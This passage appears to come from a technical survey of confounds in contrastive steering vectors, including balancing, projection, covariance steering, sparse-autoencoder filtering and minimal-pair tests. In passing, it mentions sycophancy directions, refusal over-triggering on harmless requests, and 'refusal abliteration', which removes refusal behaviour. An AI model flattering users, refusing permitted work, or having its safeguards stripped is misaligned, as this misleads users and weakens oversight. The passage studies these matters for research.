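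Some overlap is built into the design, because every vector subtracts an error from correct answers. Comparing two kinds of error directly removes the shared part only if both sets contain the same amount of it. In Llama, the difference between overthinking and missing knowledge still had a cosine of 0.86 with the correctness direction. The model was right 78% of the time on the overthinking questions and about 28% on the missing-knowledge questions, so this contrast may also separate easy questions from hard ones.

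### Balancing by design

The safest repair is to cross the concept with the confound, as in the wedding and funeral sentences, and subtract within each level of the confound. For happy and sad texts that are either about holidays or about something else, the vector is

$$v = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\left(\bar a_{\text{happy, holiday}} - \bar a_{\text{sad, holiday}}\right) + \left(\bar a_{\text{happy, other}} - \bar a_{\text{sad, other}}\right)\right].$$

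The four groups don't have to be the same size, so a researcher can also do this after collecting the texts. In the worked comparison with a 70/30 split, it would remove the topic bias and raise the cosine from 0.68 to 0.79 with 100 texts per side, and from 0.77 to 0.97 with 1,000. It also adds noise, because the small groups count as much as the large ones. At 70/30, 100 texts are as good as 84 balanced ones. At 90/10 they are as good as 36, and at 99/1 as good as 4.

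Balancing requires the researcher to know the confound and have texts for every combination of concept and confound. Those texts are not all available for the logic task, which would need contradictions that the model got right. Llama 3.2 1B got none right, and at the largest dataset size, 12 of the 18 models tested recognised fewer than 1% of contradictions.

Fomin had the same difficulty with dataset origin. Seven repairs, including several kinds of reweighting, changed average accuracy on left-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points. Reweighting can't balance origin against label when most of the datasets contain only one label.

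Balancing can also change what the direction represents. For sycophancy, where a model agrees with whatever the user seems to believe, contrastive activation addition compares an answer that agrees with the user against one that doesn't, so the vector may partly represent the answer itself. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) keeps the answer fixed and compares prompts with and without the stated belief. This removes the answer from the contrast, but the direction then represents the presence of a belief, not the model giving in to it. That suits the paper's purpose of detecting when to intervene, but finding a direction for giving in would require a different contrast.

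Matching may also weaken a direction. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026) reports that topic-matched prompts gave purer but ineffective refusal directions on the one model architecture tested, while unmatched prompts gave effective ones.

### Projecting out a known confound

If $u$ is the confound's direction, scaled to length 1, the corrected vector is

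$$v' = v - (u \cdot v)\,u.$$

Xenos and colleagues removed their planted topic this way. The neutral-text correction of emotion vectors works the same way.

The researcher needs a good estimate of $u$. For holidays, one could subtract sad texts about other things from sad texts about holidays. Subtracting sad texts about other things from happy holiday texts would put mood into $u$, and the projection would then remove mood from the vector.

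As with the neutral-text correction, even a perfect $u$ removes part of the concept if the two aren't perpendicular. Holidays are pleasant, so the model's holiday direction may well point partly towards happiness. Let $q$ be the cosine between the two directions, and suppose imbalance adds $\beta u$ to a concept effect of length 1. Without noise, the cosines with the true concept are

$$\frac{1+\beta q}{\sqrt{1+\beta^2+2\beta q}} \;\text{ before projection}, \qquad \sqrt{1-q^2} \;\text{ after it.}$$

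With $\beta = 0.8$, as in the 70/30 split:

| Cosine between concept and topic ($q$) | Before projection | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | 0.94 | 0.71 |

When $q$ and $\beta$ are both positive, projection helps only if $\beta$ exceeds $q/(1-2q^2)$, and it never helps once $q$ is above about 0.71. Projecting out a closely related topic therefore does more harm than good when the imbalance is small.

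Overlaps of this kind appeared in two experiments. Fomin removed the 16 directions that best predicted dataset origin from the activations, then retrained the probe. Average accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Changes on individual datasets ranged from a gain of 21.4 points to a loss of 34.4. About 9% of the squared length of the original probe direction lay in the span of the removed directions, compared with 0.4% expected by chance. The remainder would still have a cosine of 0.95 with the original direction, but accuracy on some datasets evidently depended on the removed part.

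In the medical experiment, Liu erased the overthinking direction from the model's activations while it answered questions. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points, whereas ten random erasures raised it by 0.3 points on average. The direction therefore contained something the model needed to answer correctly. In both experiments the researchers edited activations, which is more drastic than editing a steering vector, but the overlap would affect a steering vector too.

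### Contrastive covariance steering

Xenos and colleagues developed contrastive covariance steering for cases in which nobody has labelled the confound. It uses texts for several other concepts to find directions that vary for reasons unrelated to the target. For example, if the target is happiness, and angry, sad and frightened texts all vary in topic, then topic probably isn't specific to happiness.

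For each class $c$, let $\mu_c$ be its mean activation, and let $\mu_G$ be the average of those means. The scatter of a class is

$$S_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c}\left(a_{c,i}-\mu_G\right)\left(a_{c,i}-\mu_G\right)^\top = \Sigma_c + \delta_c\delta_c^\top,$$

where $\Sigma_c$ is the covariance within the class and $\delta_c = \mu_c - \mu_G$. For a target $t$ and a set $N$ of other classes, the method computes

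$$A_t = S_t - \frac{r}{|N|}\sum_{c \in N} S_c.$$

Along a direction $w$ of length 1, $w^\top A_t w$ is the target's spread around the common centre minus $r$ times the average spread of the other classes. The $k$ leading eigenvectors of $A_t$ are the perpendicular directions that make this quantity largest in total. With these as the columns of $W$, the steering vector is

$$v = WW^\top(\mu_t - \mu_G).$$

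On the skewed topic data, this vector scored 0.543, compared with 0.306 for the uncorrected vector, and its cosine with the topic direction was only 0.071. The method needed no topic labels, and its score here was 12% below its score on the natural mix.

How well the method works depends on $r$. Suppose there are ten classes, and 70% of the happy texts but 30% of the texts in every other class are about holidays. The effects have the same lengths as in the worked comparison, only the happy class has the happiness effect, and nothing else varies. With $k = 1$, the cosine with happiness is:

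| Weight $r$ | Cosine with happiness |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 1.00 |

The method doesn't help here at $r = 1$. A 70/30 topic split has the same variance as a 30/70 split, so the topic variation within the classes cancels. This leaves little in $A_t$ except the shift between the means, which is the biased vector we started with. A larger $r$ penalises the topic because it varies in every class.

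The settings that Xenos and colleagues chose by cross-validation partly fit this. For happiness, $r$ was 10 in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and 30 in Qwen3 8B. For sadness, it was 10 in Qwen and 8 in Gemma, but 0 in Llama, which means no penalty.

The tuned method beat six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of three models and four benchmarks. With $k = 32$ and $r = 1$ in every combination, it still beat them in 10. Some of that benefit must come from something other than the penalty on shared variation in my example, such as differences in how much each class varies or noise outside the 32 directions. On AxBench, prompting the model to express the concept still worked better than steering.

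The method shouldn't be used with happy and sad texts alone. With two classes, the common centre is halfway between their means, so $\delta_{\text{happy}} = -\delta_{\text{sad}}$ and

$$A_{\text{happy}} = \Sigma_{\text{happy}} - r\,\Sigma_{\text{sad}} + (1-r)\,\delta_{\text{happy}}\delta_{\text{happy}}^\top.$$

At $r = 1$ the difference between happy and sad disappears from the matrix, and at higher values the method penalises it. Adding texts for other emotions solves this. On AxBench, adding 5 to 10 other concepts to the single negative class clearly improved the scores. They peaked at 20 concepts and declined at 50.

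The other classes shouldn't be too similar to the target either. If the target is happiness and the other classes include joy, excitement and contentment, those classes will vary along the happiness direction, and the method will remove part of the concept. It also needs enough texts in each class to estimate a covariance, which small sets may not have.

### Matching activations after collection

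Matching can also be done on the activations themselves. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, ran a model on positive and negative texts and collected the activation at every response token. For each positive activation $a_i^+$, they found the negative activation in the same batch with the highest cosine similarity:

$$j^*(i) = \arg\max_j \cos\left(a_i^+, a_j^-\right), \qquad d_i = a_i^+ - a_{j^*(i)}^-.$$

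The same negative activation can be the partner of several positive ones, and others may go unused. This changes the makeup of the negative set, so unlike shuffling partners, it changes the average difference. If 70% of the happy texts but only 30% of the sad texts are about holidays, the partners of the happy holiday tokens will tend to come from the sad holiday texts, which then count for more than 30% of the negative average.

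The method assumes that similar activations share confounds but still differ in the concept, yet the concept also affects how similar they are. The nearest sad activation to a happy one will tend to come from a sad text that looks fairly happy, so the difference between them understates happiness. Collecting more texts makes this worse because it provides closer partners. If the two sets of activations overlapped completely, with unlimited data every partner would be identical and the difference would be zero. Real neighbours in thousands of dimensions are usually far apart, which limits the problem, but the understatement is still a reason to match on a known property such as topic where possible.

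Hiramatsu and colleagues split the contrast into parts by training a small sparse autoencoder on the differences instead of averaging them. The autoencoder had 16 directions, with about 4 active for each difference. For one contrast, between medical and general answers, the useful directions in one layer of Qwen2.5 7B represented cell signalling, medical treatment, research studies and disease.

The researchers checked consistency by having a language model name the concept that steering had added to each of 128 responses, then measuring how similar the names were. For the medical contrast, the average similarity was 0.33 to 0.46 for the separate directions and 0.14 to 0.21 for the difference in means. On a second dataset, of safe and unsafe responses, the separate directions were more consistent on average in three of four settings.

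Part of this improvement came from discarding directions that language-model judges found irrelevant, unclear or redundant. Hiramatsu and colleagues applied the same selection to randomly chosen differences, and the autoencoder's directions still did better in most settings. The random differences also came from matched activations, so this comparison doesn't measure how much matching helps.

A researcher who splits a vector into parts still has to decide which parts belong to the concept. For a happy/sad contrast, the parts might represent smiling, holidays and exclamation marks.

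### Filtering with sparse autoencoders

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, used an autoencoder that others had already trained on general text. It has 131,072 features for Llama 3.1 8B. Their method:

1. computes each feature's average activity in the positive and negative sets;
2. keeps the $k$ features whose averages differ most, and sets the others to zero;
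3. rebuilds every activation from the remaining features, adding back the part the autoencoder couldn't reproduce;
4. computes the difference in means, or trains a probe, on the rebuilt activations.

This filter relies on irrelevant features differing little between the sets, which is reasonable for noise but wrong for a systematic confound. A holiday feature active in 70% of happy texts and 30% of sad ones differs a lot between the sets, so the filter would keep it. It could also discard a weak but genuine sign of happiness in favour of the holiday feature.

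The results for noise are mixed as well. Zhao and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B towards six behaviours and measured how many of 50 responses per behaviour changed as intended. For the difference in means, the average success rate across behaviours was 19.7% without filtering and between 19.0 and 23.3% with it, depending on $k$. For probes, filtering lowered the average from 17.3% to between 12.3 and 16.3%. Filtering looks better if one picks the best of four values of $k$ for each behaviour, as the paper does when comparing methods, but with 50 prompts a value can easily do best by chance.

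Fomin used a more suitable test for finding systematic confounds. It retrains the probe without each dataset in turn and checks whether a feature keeps its weight. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ with all datasets and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight without dataset $i$, the score is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

A feature that loses most of its weight when one dataset is missing probably depends on that dataset. With a cutoff of 0.5, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features in Llama 3.1 8B failed this test. Six of the 14 separated malicious from harmless prompts well in the full data, so a filter that keeps the features with the largest differences would probably have kept them. Removing all 14 hardly changed the probe's performance because other features carried similar information, which suggests that a confound is easier to find in a list of features than to remove.

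### Collecting the missing combinations

All of these repairs fail when the concept and the confound always occur together. For example, the loosest design from the first section compares cheerful holiday reviews with letters of condolence. Without sad reviews or happy letters, researchers cannot balance the sets or estimate the difference between reviews and letters separately from mood. Projecting out the difference between the two collections would remove the entire vector.

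Adding a few texts can greatly reduce a confound. Suppose the difference between reviews and letters has an effect of length 2, perpendicular to mood, and the other lengths are the same as in the worked comparison. With 1,000 cheerful reviews and 1,000 sad letters, the extracted direction would have a cosine of 0.45 with mood, and more texts of the same kinds wouldn't improve it. Adding 50 sad reviews and 50 cheerful letters, subtracting the sad mean from the cheerful mean within each kind of text, and averaging the two differences would raise the cosine to 0.89. This assumes that mood has the same effect in both kinds of text. If it doesn't, the result is an average of the two effects, which may still be what the researcher wants.

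## Confounds that remain in minimal pairs

The sentences in a minimal pair, such as "a teacher is happy" and "a teacher is sad", share their topic, source and length, so a researcher has little left to balance or project out. But changing "sad" to "happy" changes more than the mood. It also changes the input embedding, how surprising the word is, and which words the model predicts next. If every pair swaps the same two words, these side effects are the same in every pair and don't average out.

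### The identity of the changed word

At the mood word, the difference between the two activations includes the difference between the stored vectors for "happy" and "sad". Adding other word pairs, such as "cheerful" and "gloomy", averages out what is peculiar to one pair, but not what the happy words have in common besides mood. If most of the sad words were participles, like "heartbroken" and "devastated", and most of the happy ones were ordinary adjectives, the vector would contain that difference however many pairs the researcher added. Reading the activations at a later token that both prompts share helps only partly, for the reasons given in the section on token positions.

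*AutoLexSteer* describes a way to evoke a word without writing it. Each prompt lists clues to a word, as in a guessing game. For a vector from "treasury" to "bank", one prompt lists "money", "finance", "teller" and "account", which suggest "bank". The other keeps "money" and "finance" but ends with "bonds" and "reserve", which suggest "treasury". The shared clues keep both prompts on the same subject. GPT-4o wrote 500 pairs of lists for each pair of words. The researchers discarded any pair of lists that contained either word, a variant or a near-synonym, and any whose lengths differed by more than two tokens. About 130 pairs remained after further checks. The vector is the difference in mean activations at the last token of the prompt.

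The researchers tested vectors for 15 target words on unfinished sentences, and a language model scored each completion from 0 to 2 for how far it shifted towards the target. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average score was 1.28 for sentences that already suggested the target word, 0.66 for sentences that suggested the source word, and 0.18 for unrelated sentences. The 0.66 average is the most informative, because the researchers chose the first group of sentences to usually lead to the target word even without steering.

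For comparison, the researchers steered with the difference between the two words' stored vectors, which contains word identity and no context. This scored only 0.21 on sentences that suggested the source word. In one example, the model steered this way completed "The government moved public reserves to the" with "bank of the river", while with the clue-based vector it wrote "bank for safekeeping". So the stored vectors alone don't specify the intended meaning. The researchers didn't extract a vector from matched sentences containing "bank" and "treasury", so the experiment doesn't show that clues work better than naming the word.

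The activations may also represent the omitted word because the model predicts it. At the end of the prompt, the model is about to predict "bank", and activations at that position often represent the upcoming output. In a happy/sad version with clues like "laughter" and "tears", the activations would therefore probably still represent the mood words, even though the text omits them. This version could also pick up the typical signs of each mood, as the emotion stories did when their writers had to avoid the emotion words.

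### Frequency and surprise

A word's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the model gives "happy" a probability of 2% in some sentence and "sad" 0.5%, "sad" is two bits more surprising. Suppose one bit of surprise adds a vector $u$ to the activation, whatever the word is. The difference in means then contains

$$\left(\bar s_{\text{happy}} - \bar s_{\text{sad}}\right) u,$$

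where $\bar s$ is the average surprise on each side. Matching the words' overall frequencies helps only partly, because the rest of the sentence also affects how surprising they are.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, show how much a direction can depend on the probabilities the model assigns to answers. They trained probes to distinguish right from wrong answers to questions on science, social bias and safety, using the activation at the end of each answer. In one condition, the model assigned a higher probability to the right answer in each training pair, and in the other, to the wrong answer. They labeled the right answers positive in both conditions.

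In all twelve combinations of four models and three datasets, the probes from the first condition did better on the same new questions than a baseline that ranked answers by their average log probability, and the probes from the second did worse. Probes trained only on pairs of wrong answers, with the more probable one labelled positive, could still pick out right answers, and they beat the baseline on the science and safety questions.

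Steering gave a similar result in Gemma 3 4B. A single vector, built to favour right answers, favoured whichever answer the model already assigned a higher probability, whether it was right or wrong.

Yu and colleagues conclude that these directions represent the model's answer probabilities rather than concepts such as correctness. But correctness is hard to separate from probability, because a model that represents which answer it believes is right will usually also give that answer a higher probability. A direction for belief would then behave in much the same way. Mood has no such link, since a sad sentence can be entirely predictable. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of a happy/sad vector is surprise, but researchers can use the same design to find out. They could extract one vector from pairs in which the happy word is more probable and another from pairs in which the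 sad word is more probable, then compare the two. If the vectors pointed in very different directions, surprise would be a likely cause.

### Ungrammatical sentences and negation

Researchers who avoid pairs with one ungrammatical sentence, such as BLiMP's, can still create some by accident, for example when a program puts a noun like "joy" into a slot meant for adjectives. If 10% of the happy sentences contain an error and none of the sad ones do, the vector includes 10% of the error's effect. The errors' effects cancel if the errors are equally common on both sides and have the same effect.

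Negation often forces other changes in a sentence. "She likes the song" becomes "she does not like the song", which adds "does" and changes "likes" to "like". Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* by using only English sentences with a form of "be" or a verb such as "will" or "can". For example, "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight" differ only in "not". Position is still a small confound, because "finish" comes one token later in the negative sentence.

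When a concept has no convenient opposite, the easiest way to write a negative prompt is to add "not". *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin et al., 2024) lists 39 pairs of opposed instructions, such as "You are politically liberal" and "You are not politically liberal". In 35 of them, only the negative instruction contains "not". Tan and colleagues used these instructions to vary their test conditions, but subtracting one instruction's activations from the other's would give a mixture of liberalism and affirmation. Vectors for unrelated traits would then share the affirmation part, which could make them look related.

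A happy/sad set can balance negation by using it on both sides. The positive sentences would be "The teacher is happy" and "The teacher is not sad", and the negative ones "The teacher is sad" and "The teacher is not happy". The average effect of "not" then cancels. But the mood effect becomes smaller, because "not sad" describes a weaker mood than "happy", so the set would need more pairs.

### Habits of a single template

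Whatever the template contributes equally to both sentences cancels, so the template affects the vector only by changing the difference between the moods. After "the teacher was happy", the model may predict "to" and a verb, while after "the teacher was sad" it may predict "about" or a full stop. A vector from this template can therefore contain the difference between those predictions. In "the happy teacher" and "the sad teacher", a noun follows either word, so much of that difference should disappear.

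The template's effect on the extracted vector varies a lot. Nguyen and colleagues extracted vectors while models translated sentences. Changing the language named in the instruction had almost no effect, with cosines of at least 0.99 between the resulting vectors in all six models. Braun compared seven prompt types and found cosines as low as 0.07. Braun's prompt types differed in which texts were contrasted and at which token, whereas the translation prompts kept both the same.

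Tan and colleagues tested whether steering vectors extracted with a plain prompt still worked when the prompt included instructions for or against the behaviour. The behaviours that were easiest to steer with the plain prompt mostly remained so in Llama 2 7B Chat (rank correlation 0.89), but less consistently in Qwen 1.5 14B Chat (0.69). On average, steering worked less well under the new instructions, particularly in Qwen. A template can therefore affect both the vector and the situations in which it works.

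### Answer letters

In answer-letter pairs, the changed token is only a label for the answer, and the researcher can choose which letter goes with which answer. Let $\ell$ be the effect of reading "B" instead of "A", and suppose the target answer is B in a fraction $p$ of the items. Those items add $\ell$ to the difference and the others subtract it, so the vector keeps

$$p\,\ell - (1-p)\,\ell = (2p-1)\,\ell.$$

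With $p = 0.6$, 20% of the letter effect remains. If the full letter effect is five times as long as the behaviour's effect, the remainder and the behaviour's effect are equally long. If they are also perpendicular, the vector has a cosine of only 0.71 with the behaviour's effect.

Assigning the letters by coin toss typically leaves an imbalance of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so with 100 items, 10% of the letter effect remains. Making exactly half the target answers B is better. Using every item twice, with the options in both orders, is better still, because the letter effect then cancels within each item even if it differs between items.

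Tan and colleagues found that balancing the answer letters didn't make steering independent of them. They used 40 datasets, each split about equally between the possible letters. For each question, they measured how fast the target answer's score rose relative to the other answer's as they increased the steering strength. In many datasets, this rate depended on whether the target was A or B, and the favoured letter varied between datasets. One corrigibility dataset was easier to steer when the target was B, while a dataset on whether the model knows it is a language model was easier to steer when the target was A. Where the answers were "Yes" and "No", the vectors usually steered better towards "Yes".

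Balancing the answer letters removes their average difference from the vector, but later layers can still turn the vector into a preference for one letter. Suppose that adding the vector raises the target answer's score relative to the other answer's by $b$, and also raises B's score relative to A's by $k$. The total effect is $b + k$ when the target is B and $b - k$ when it is A. With $b = 1$ and $k = 2$, these are 3 and −1, so the vector favors the target on average but shifts the model away from it on the half of questions where the target is A.

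Tan and colleagues found two separate clusters of questions in several datasets, and in some of these datasets nearly half the questions moved the wrong way. The answer letter and the choice between "Yes" and "No" accounted for much of the variation in some datasets but little in others, so they can't be its only cause.

Later work is more favourable to the vector itself. In *AmbiSteer*, Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) wanted three models that answer questions about images to ask for clarification, or cover several possibilities, when a question was ambiguous. They extracted answer-letter vectors and used each as a classifier. In the layers they steered, the vectors separated the two kinds of answer with at least 99.2% accuracy but distinguished A from B no better than chance. In early layers, the vectors distinguished the letters well. Even a slight imbalance in the letters could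 cause this, because the behaviour has hardly any effect in those layers and the letter would make up most of the vector.

This shows that the vectors contained little of the letter effect where Riedler and colleagues used them. It doesn't rule out the problem Tan and colleagues found, which concerns a vector's effect on the output. Gao and colleagues' experiment, described in the section on token positions, is more relevant to that problem because they measured the push towards a letter and nearly removed it by reading the activation before the question and options.

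Changing the labels doesn't help if the model gives the same answer almost every time. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* replaced "entailment" and "contradiction" in its logic task with letters or with "Yes" and "No". The model still recognised no contradictions, and the difference between its right and wrong answers still lay along the direction for the label.

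The content of the answer options can also confound a direction. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) examines a contrastive direction for social bias, using questions that offer "unknown" as an answer. The direction mostly changed how often the model chose "unknown". Its cosine similarity with a direction for the model's preference between the other answers averaged −0.016 over eleven categories of bias. At one steering strength, steering with the contrastive direction raised the rate of "unknown" answers by 7 percentage points and lowered accuracy on questions with a clear answer from 48.3% to 45.8%.

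A second direction, designed not to affect the rate of "unknown" answers, changed it by only half a point, raised accuracy to 49.3%, and reduced the biased preference more than the original direction did. But in Llama 3.2 3B, the original direction was less confounded with "unknown" answers, and the redesigned one increased the biased preference. A happy/sad question with the options "I feel happy" and "I don't have feelings" would have the same flaw, because the vector could represent willingness to claim any feeling at all.

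### The vector depends on what the researcher subtracts

Happy minus sad and happy minus neutral are different vectors even with perfect data. In the notation of the section on loosely matched prompts, $g$ is what emotional text has in common and $h$ is what separates happy from sad. Happy minus sad is $2h$, while happy minus neutral is $g + h$. If $g$ and $h$ are perpendicular, the cosine between them is

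$$\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert g\rVert^2 + \lVert h\rVert^2}}.$$

If $g$ is 1.4 times as long as $h$, this is 0.58. Both vectors are valid, but steering with happy minus neutral would also make the text more emotional. Happy minus sad is needed to turn sad replies into happy ones, while happy minus neutral may be better for detecting happiness in technical text.

The vector for a single word also depends on the words it is compared with. A common method is to ask the model to talk about a word, record the activation just before the reply, and subtract the average activation for a list of other words. If $a(w)$ is the activation for the word $w$ and $\mu_X$ is the average for list $X$, the vector for $w$ is $a(w) - \mu_X$. Switching from $X$ to another list $Y$ adds $\mu_X - \mu_Y$ to every word's vector. With a list of objects such as "bucket" and "violin", the vector for "happy" would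 include the difference between moods and objects.

Longer lists remove only the chance part of this dependence. If two separate lists of $n$ words come from the same pool, and the words' activations scatter independently around the pool's mean, the vectors the two lists give for the same word should have a cosine of about $n/(n+1)$. This is 0.99 for lists of 100 words and 0.5 for a single comparison word. Lists from different pools would give different vectors at any length.

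*AutoLexSteer*'s vectors from different source words to the same target have cosines of 0.3 to 0.4 with each other. These values are not evidence of a common "bank" direction, because sharing a target would be enough to give a cosine of 0.5 if the two source words and the target were equally far apart, forming a triangle with angles of 60 degrees. The measured cosines are lower, perhaps because GPT-4o wrote new clues for the target with every source word.

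The dependence also affected steering. The vector from "treasury" to "bank" reliably turned "treasury" completions into "bank", but it often produced some other word when the sentence would have ended in "lender". Averaging the vectors from five source words raised the score on sentences that suggested a source word from 0.66 to 0.79, although the 0.66 came from testing one source word and the 0.79 from testing all five. The averaged vector scored 0.59 on source words left out of the average. Averaging the differences between happiness and each of sadness, calm and anger could similarly give a direction for happiness in general rather than the opposite of sadness.

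### From artificial pairs to ordinary text

Directions extracted from artificial pairs also need to work on ordinary text. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested answer-letter vectors for seven behaviours in four chat models. The choice of layer and strength carried over well to new multiple-choice questions, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the effects on the two sets of questions. The sycophancy vectors also changed open-ended replies, but the refusal and hallucination vectors didn't do so uniformly. Success on more questions of the same format is therefore weak evidence that a vector will change open-ended replies.

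Extracting the vector from full written responses doesn't necessarily solve this. Riedler and colleagues compared such vectors with ones extracted from answer letters to the same questions. The written responses were closer to the text they wanted to steer, but they also differed in length and wording. The answer-letter vectors worked more consistently, but they had an advantage because the researchers had used them to choose the layers.

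Neither kind of vector had much effect alone. With answer-letter vectors, the three models asked for clarification on fewer than 20% of the ambiguous questions in one dataset. One model asked for clarification 3% of the time with steering alone, 44% with an instruction alone, and 92% with both.

*AutoLexSteer* also uses open-ended replies to compare answer-letter vectors with vectors built from clue lists for refusal and honesty. On harmful requests, the clue-based vector scored 1.66 out of 2 for refusal and the answer-letter vector scored 1.36. On harmless requests, where refusal is a mistake, they scored 0.28 and 0.58, compared with 0.08 without steering. The results for honesty were similar. But each clue-based vector averaged three contrasts, such as refusing versus complying and refusing versus explaining, so the advantage may come from the variety of contrasts rather than from avoiding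 letters.

The most direct test of artificial pairs on longer text is Nguyen and colleagues' study of negation. They had a language model write 350 pairs of short sentences in each of English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. For each language, they used 150 pairs to extract a vector, 100 to choose settings and 100 for testing, with no negated verb or adjective appearing in more than one set. They read the activation at the first token of that verb or adjective, which is usually the same word in both sentences. Adding the vector to the source sentence's activations should make the model's translation negative, and subtracting it should make a negative translation positive.

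A translation counted as a success only if it changed in this way, kept its other content and stayed in the right language. On the short English sentences, the six models added negation in 87 to 99% of cases and removed it in 77 to 95%. Random vectors of the same length never added negation in a typical run and removed it at most 8% of the time, so adding negation is the stricter test.

Nguyen and colleagues then took the English vector from three of the models and applied it to 216 sentences from FLORES-200, a translation benchmark, in all four languages. Each had a counterpart in which a language model had reversed the negation. They also tested short sentences in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, which they hadn't used for extraction. The ranges in the table are over languages:

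| Model | Longer sentences, adding | Longer sentences, removing | New languages, adding | New languages, removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 91–95% | 99–100% | 97–100% | 94–99% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 84–88% | 98–99% | 98–100% | 95–99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58–86% | 65–95% | 86–98% | 88–95% |

For Gemma and Qwen, 150 artificial pairs were enough to find a direction that works on longer sentences and in other languages. A vector that only represented the English word "not" would be unlikely to do this, since French negates with two words around the verb and Chinese often joins the negation marker to the verb.

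Llama did much worse on the longer sentences outside English. It added negation to only 58% of the Vietnamese sentences, 63% of the Chinese and 67% of the French. Its French vector removed negation from only 43 to 61% of short sentences in other languages. Two smaller models did poorly even within one language. Qwen3 4B added negation to 60% of the French sentences, and Gemma 3 1B to 65% of the Vietnamese ones.

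The figures for the longer sentences are probably somewhat too high. People checked 1,728 translations for Gemma 3 4B and rejected 106 that a language-model judge had counted as successes. They accepted only 3 that the judge had rejected, so the judge overstated the overall success rate by about 6 percentage points. The researchers also steered only the tokens of the main clause, which they had marked beforehand, and ordinary text doesn't come with those marks.

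Nguyen and colleagues found some evidence that the effect extends beyond explicit words for "not". In 44 cases, a model had translated a negated Chinese sentence with a word like "unwilling" or "unclear", and subtracting the vector reversed the meaning in 30 of them. However, they applied the vector to the Chinese sentence, which contained an explicit negation. The result shows that the change carries through to different wording in the translation, but not that the vector can remove the negation from "unwilling" in a source sentence.

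The study also gives a reason to check cosines between vectors coordinate by coordinate. In Gemma 3 4B and 12B, the vectors from the four languages had average cosines of 0.96 and 0.97, but a single coordinate accounted for 84 to 93% of each vector's squared length. Removing that coordinate lowered the cosines to 0.64 and 0.67 and changed the success rates by about half a percentage point on average. The vectors were still similar, but most of their original agreement came from a coordinate that had almost no effect on negation.

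Mood is a harder case than negation because only a few words mark negation, while almost any event can suggest a mood. In a comparable test, an editor would reverse the mood of naturally occurring sentences that imply a mood without naming it, and researchers would apply a happy/sad vector from the adjective pairs to both versions.

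## Testing what the direction carries

A happy/sad vector that reverses the mood of ordinary sentences may also encode word frequency, setting or surprise. No single test can rule out all of these, so it helps to know which ones each test would detect.

### Split halves and left-out templates

The first test is the earlier comparison of vectors from two halves of the prompt set that share no templates or mood words. With only a few templates, a researcher can instead leave out one at a time and compare the vector from the remaining templates with the vector from the left-out one. Comparing the remaining templates' vector with the full set's vector would overstate the agreement.

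The small happy/sad set has three frames. If each frame's vector were the sum of the mood effect and an effect specific to that frame, with all the effects of length 1 and perpendicular to each other, the vector from two frames would have a cosine of 0.94 with the vector from all three, but only 0.58 with the vector from the third frame alone.

Sood (2025), in *One Concept at a Time*, proposes making both comparisons for directions extracted from minimal pairs, and checking whether each direction follows the intended concept and whether it overlaps with others. If the vectors are unstable or don't follow the concept, Sood recommends reporting that this model and these pairs don't give a clean direction. Checking stability alone can't reveal a confound that every template shares.

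### Pairs that differ only in a confound

To look for a specific confound, one can write new pairs that differ only in that property and project their differences onto the vector. Let $p_{\text{confound}}$ be the average projection of these pairs and $p_{\text{mood}}$ the average for new pairs that differ only in mood. The leakage ratio is

$$L = \frac{p_{\text{confound}}}{p_{\text{mood}}}.$$

The numbers in this example are invented:

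| What differs | Example | Average projection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | "The clerk was merry" minus "The clerk was glum" | 2.0 | 1 |
| Word frequency | "The clerk was happy" minus "The clerk was merry" | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Setting | "At the wedding, the clerk was busy" minus the same at a funeral | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Length | "The clerk stood by the old wooden desk" minus "The clerk stood by the desk" | −0.1 | −0.05 |

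Replacing a rare mood word with a common one changes the happiness score a quarter as much as replacing a sad word with a happy one. "Happy" and "merry" might also differ in strength, so the frequency pairs should include sad words, such as "sad" minus "glum". Differences in strength would then shift the projections in opposite directions and roughly cancel out.

The ratio for setting is larger but harder to interpret, because weddings really are happier than funerals. Suppose the mood effect $c$ and the setting effect $u$ both have length 1 and a cosine of $q$, and the extracted vector is $c + \beta u$. Then

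$$L = \frac{q+\beta}{1+q\beta}.$$

The ratio equals the bias $\beta$ when $q = 0$, but when $q = 0.3$ even a perfect mood vector has a ratio of 0.3. The small happy/sad set already balances weddings and funerals, so a high ratio there would probably come from a real overlap between setting and mood. If the data are unbalanced, the researcher could balance the settings, extract the vector again and see whether the ratio falls.

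The mood pairs need to be new because the vector also contains noise from the pairs used to extract it. In the earlier worked comparison, with ten unbiased minimal pairs, the average projection is 1.22 for the original pairs and 0.82 for new ones. Using the original pairs would make every leakage ratio a third too small.

As a related check, Sood suggests measuring how much each original pair differs in length, sentiment and similar properties, and correlating these differences with the pair's projection. This doesn't work for a confound that is the same in every pair. If the happy sentence is always one token longer, the length difference doesn't vary, so it can't be correlated with the projection. Separate confound pairs can detect such a confound, but only if the researcher thought to test for it.

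### Steering held-out text

The first two tests examine activations, so they don't show whether the vector changes what the model writes. To test that, the researcher steers the model with the vector on held-out prompts and compares the effect with that of control directions of the same length.

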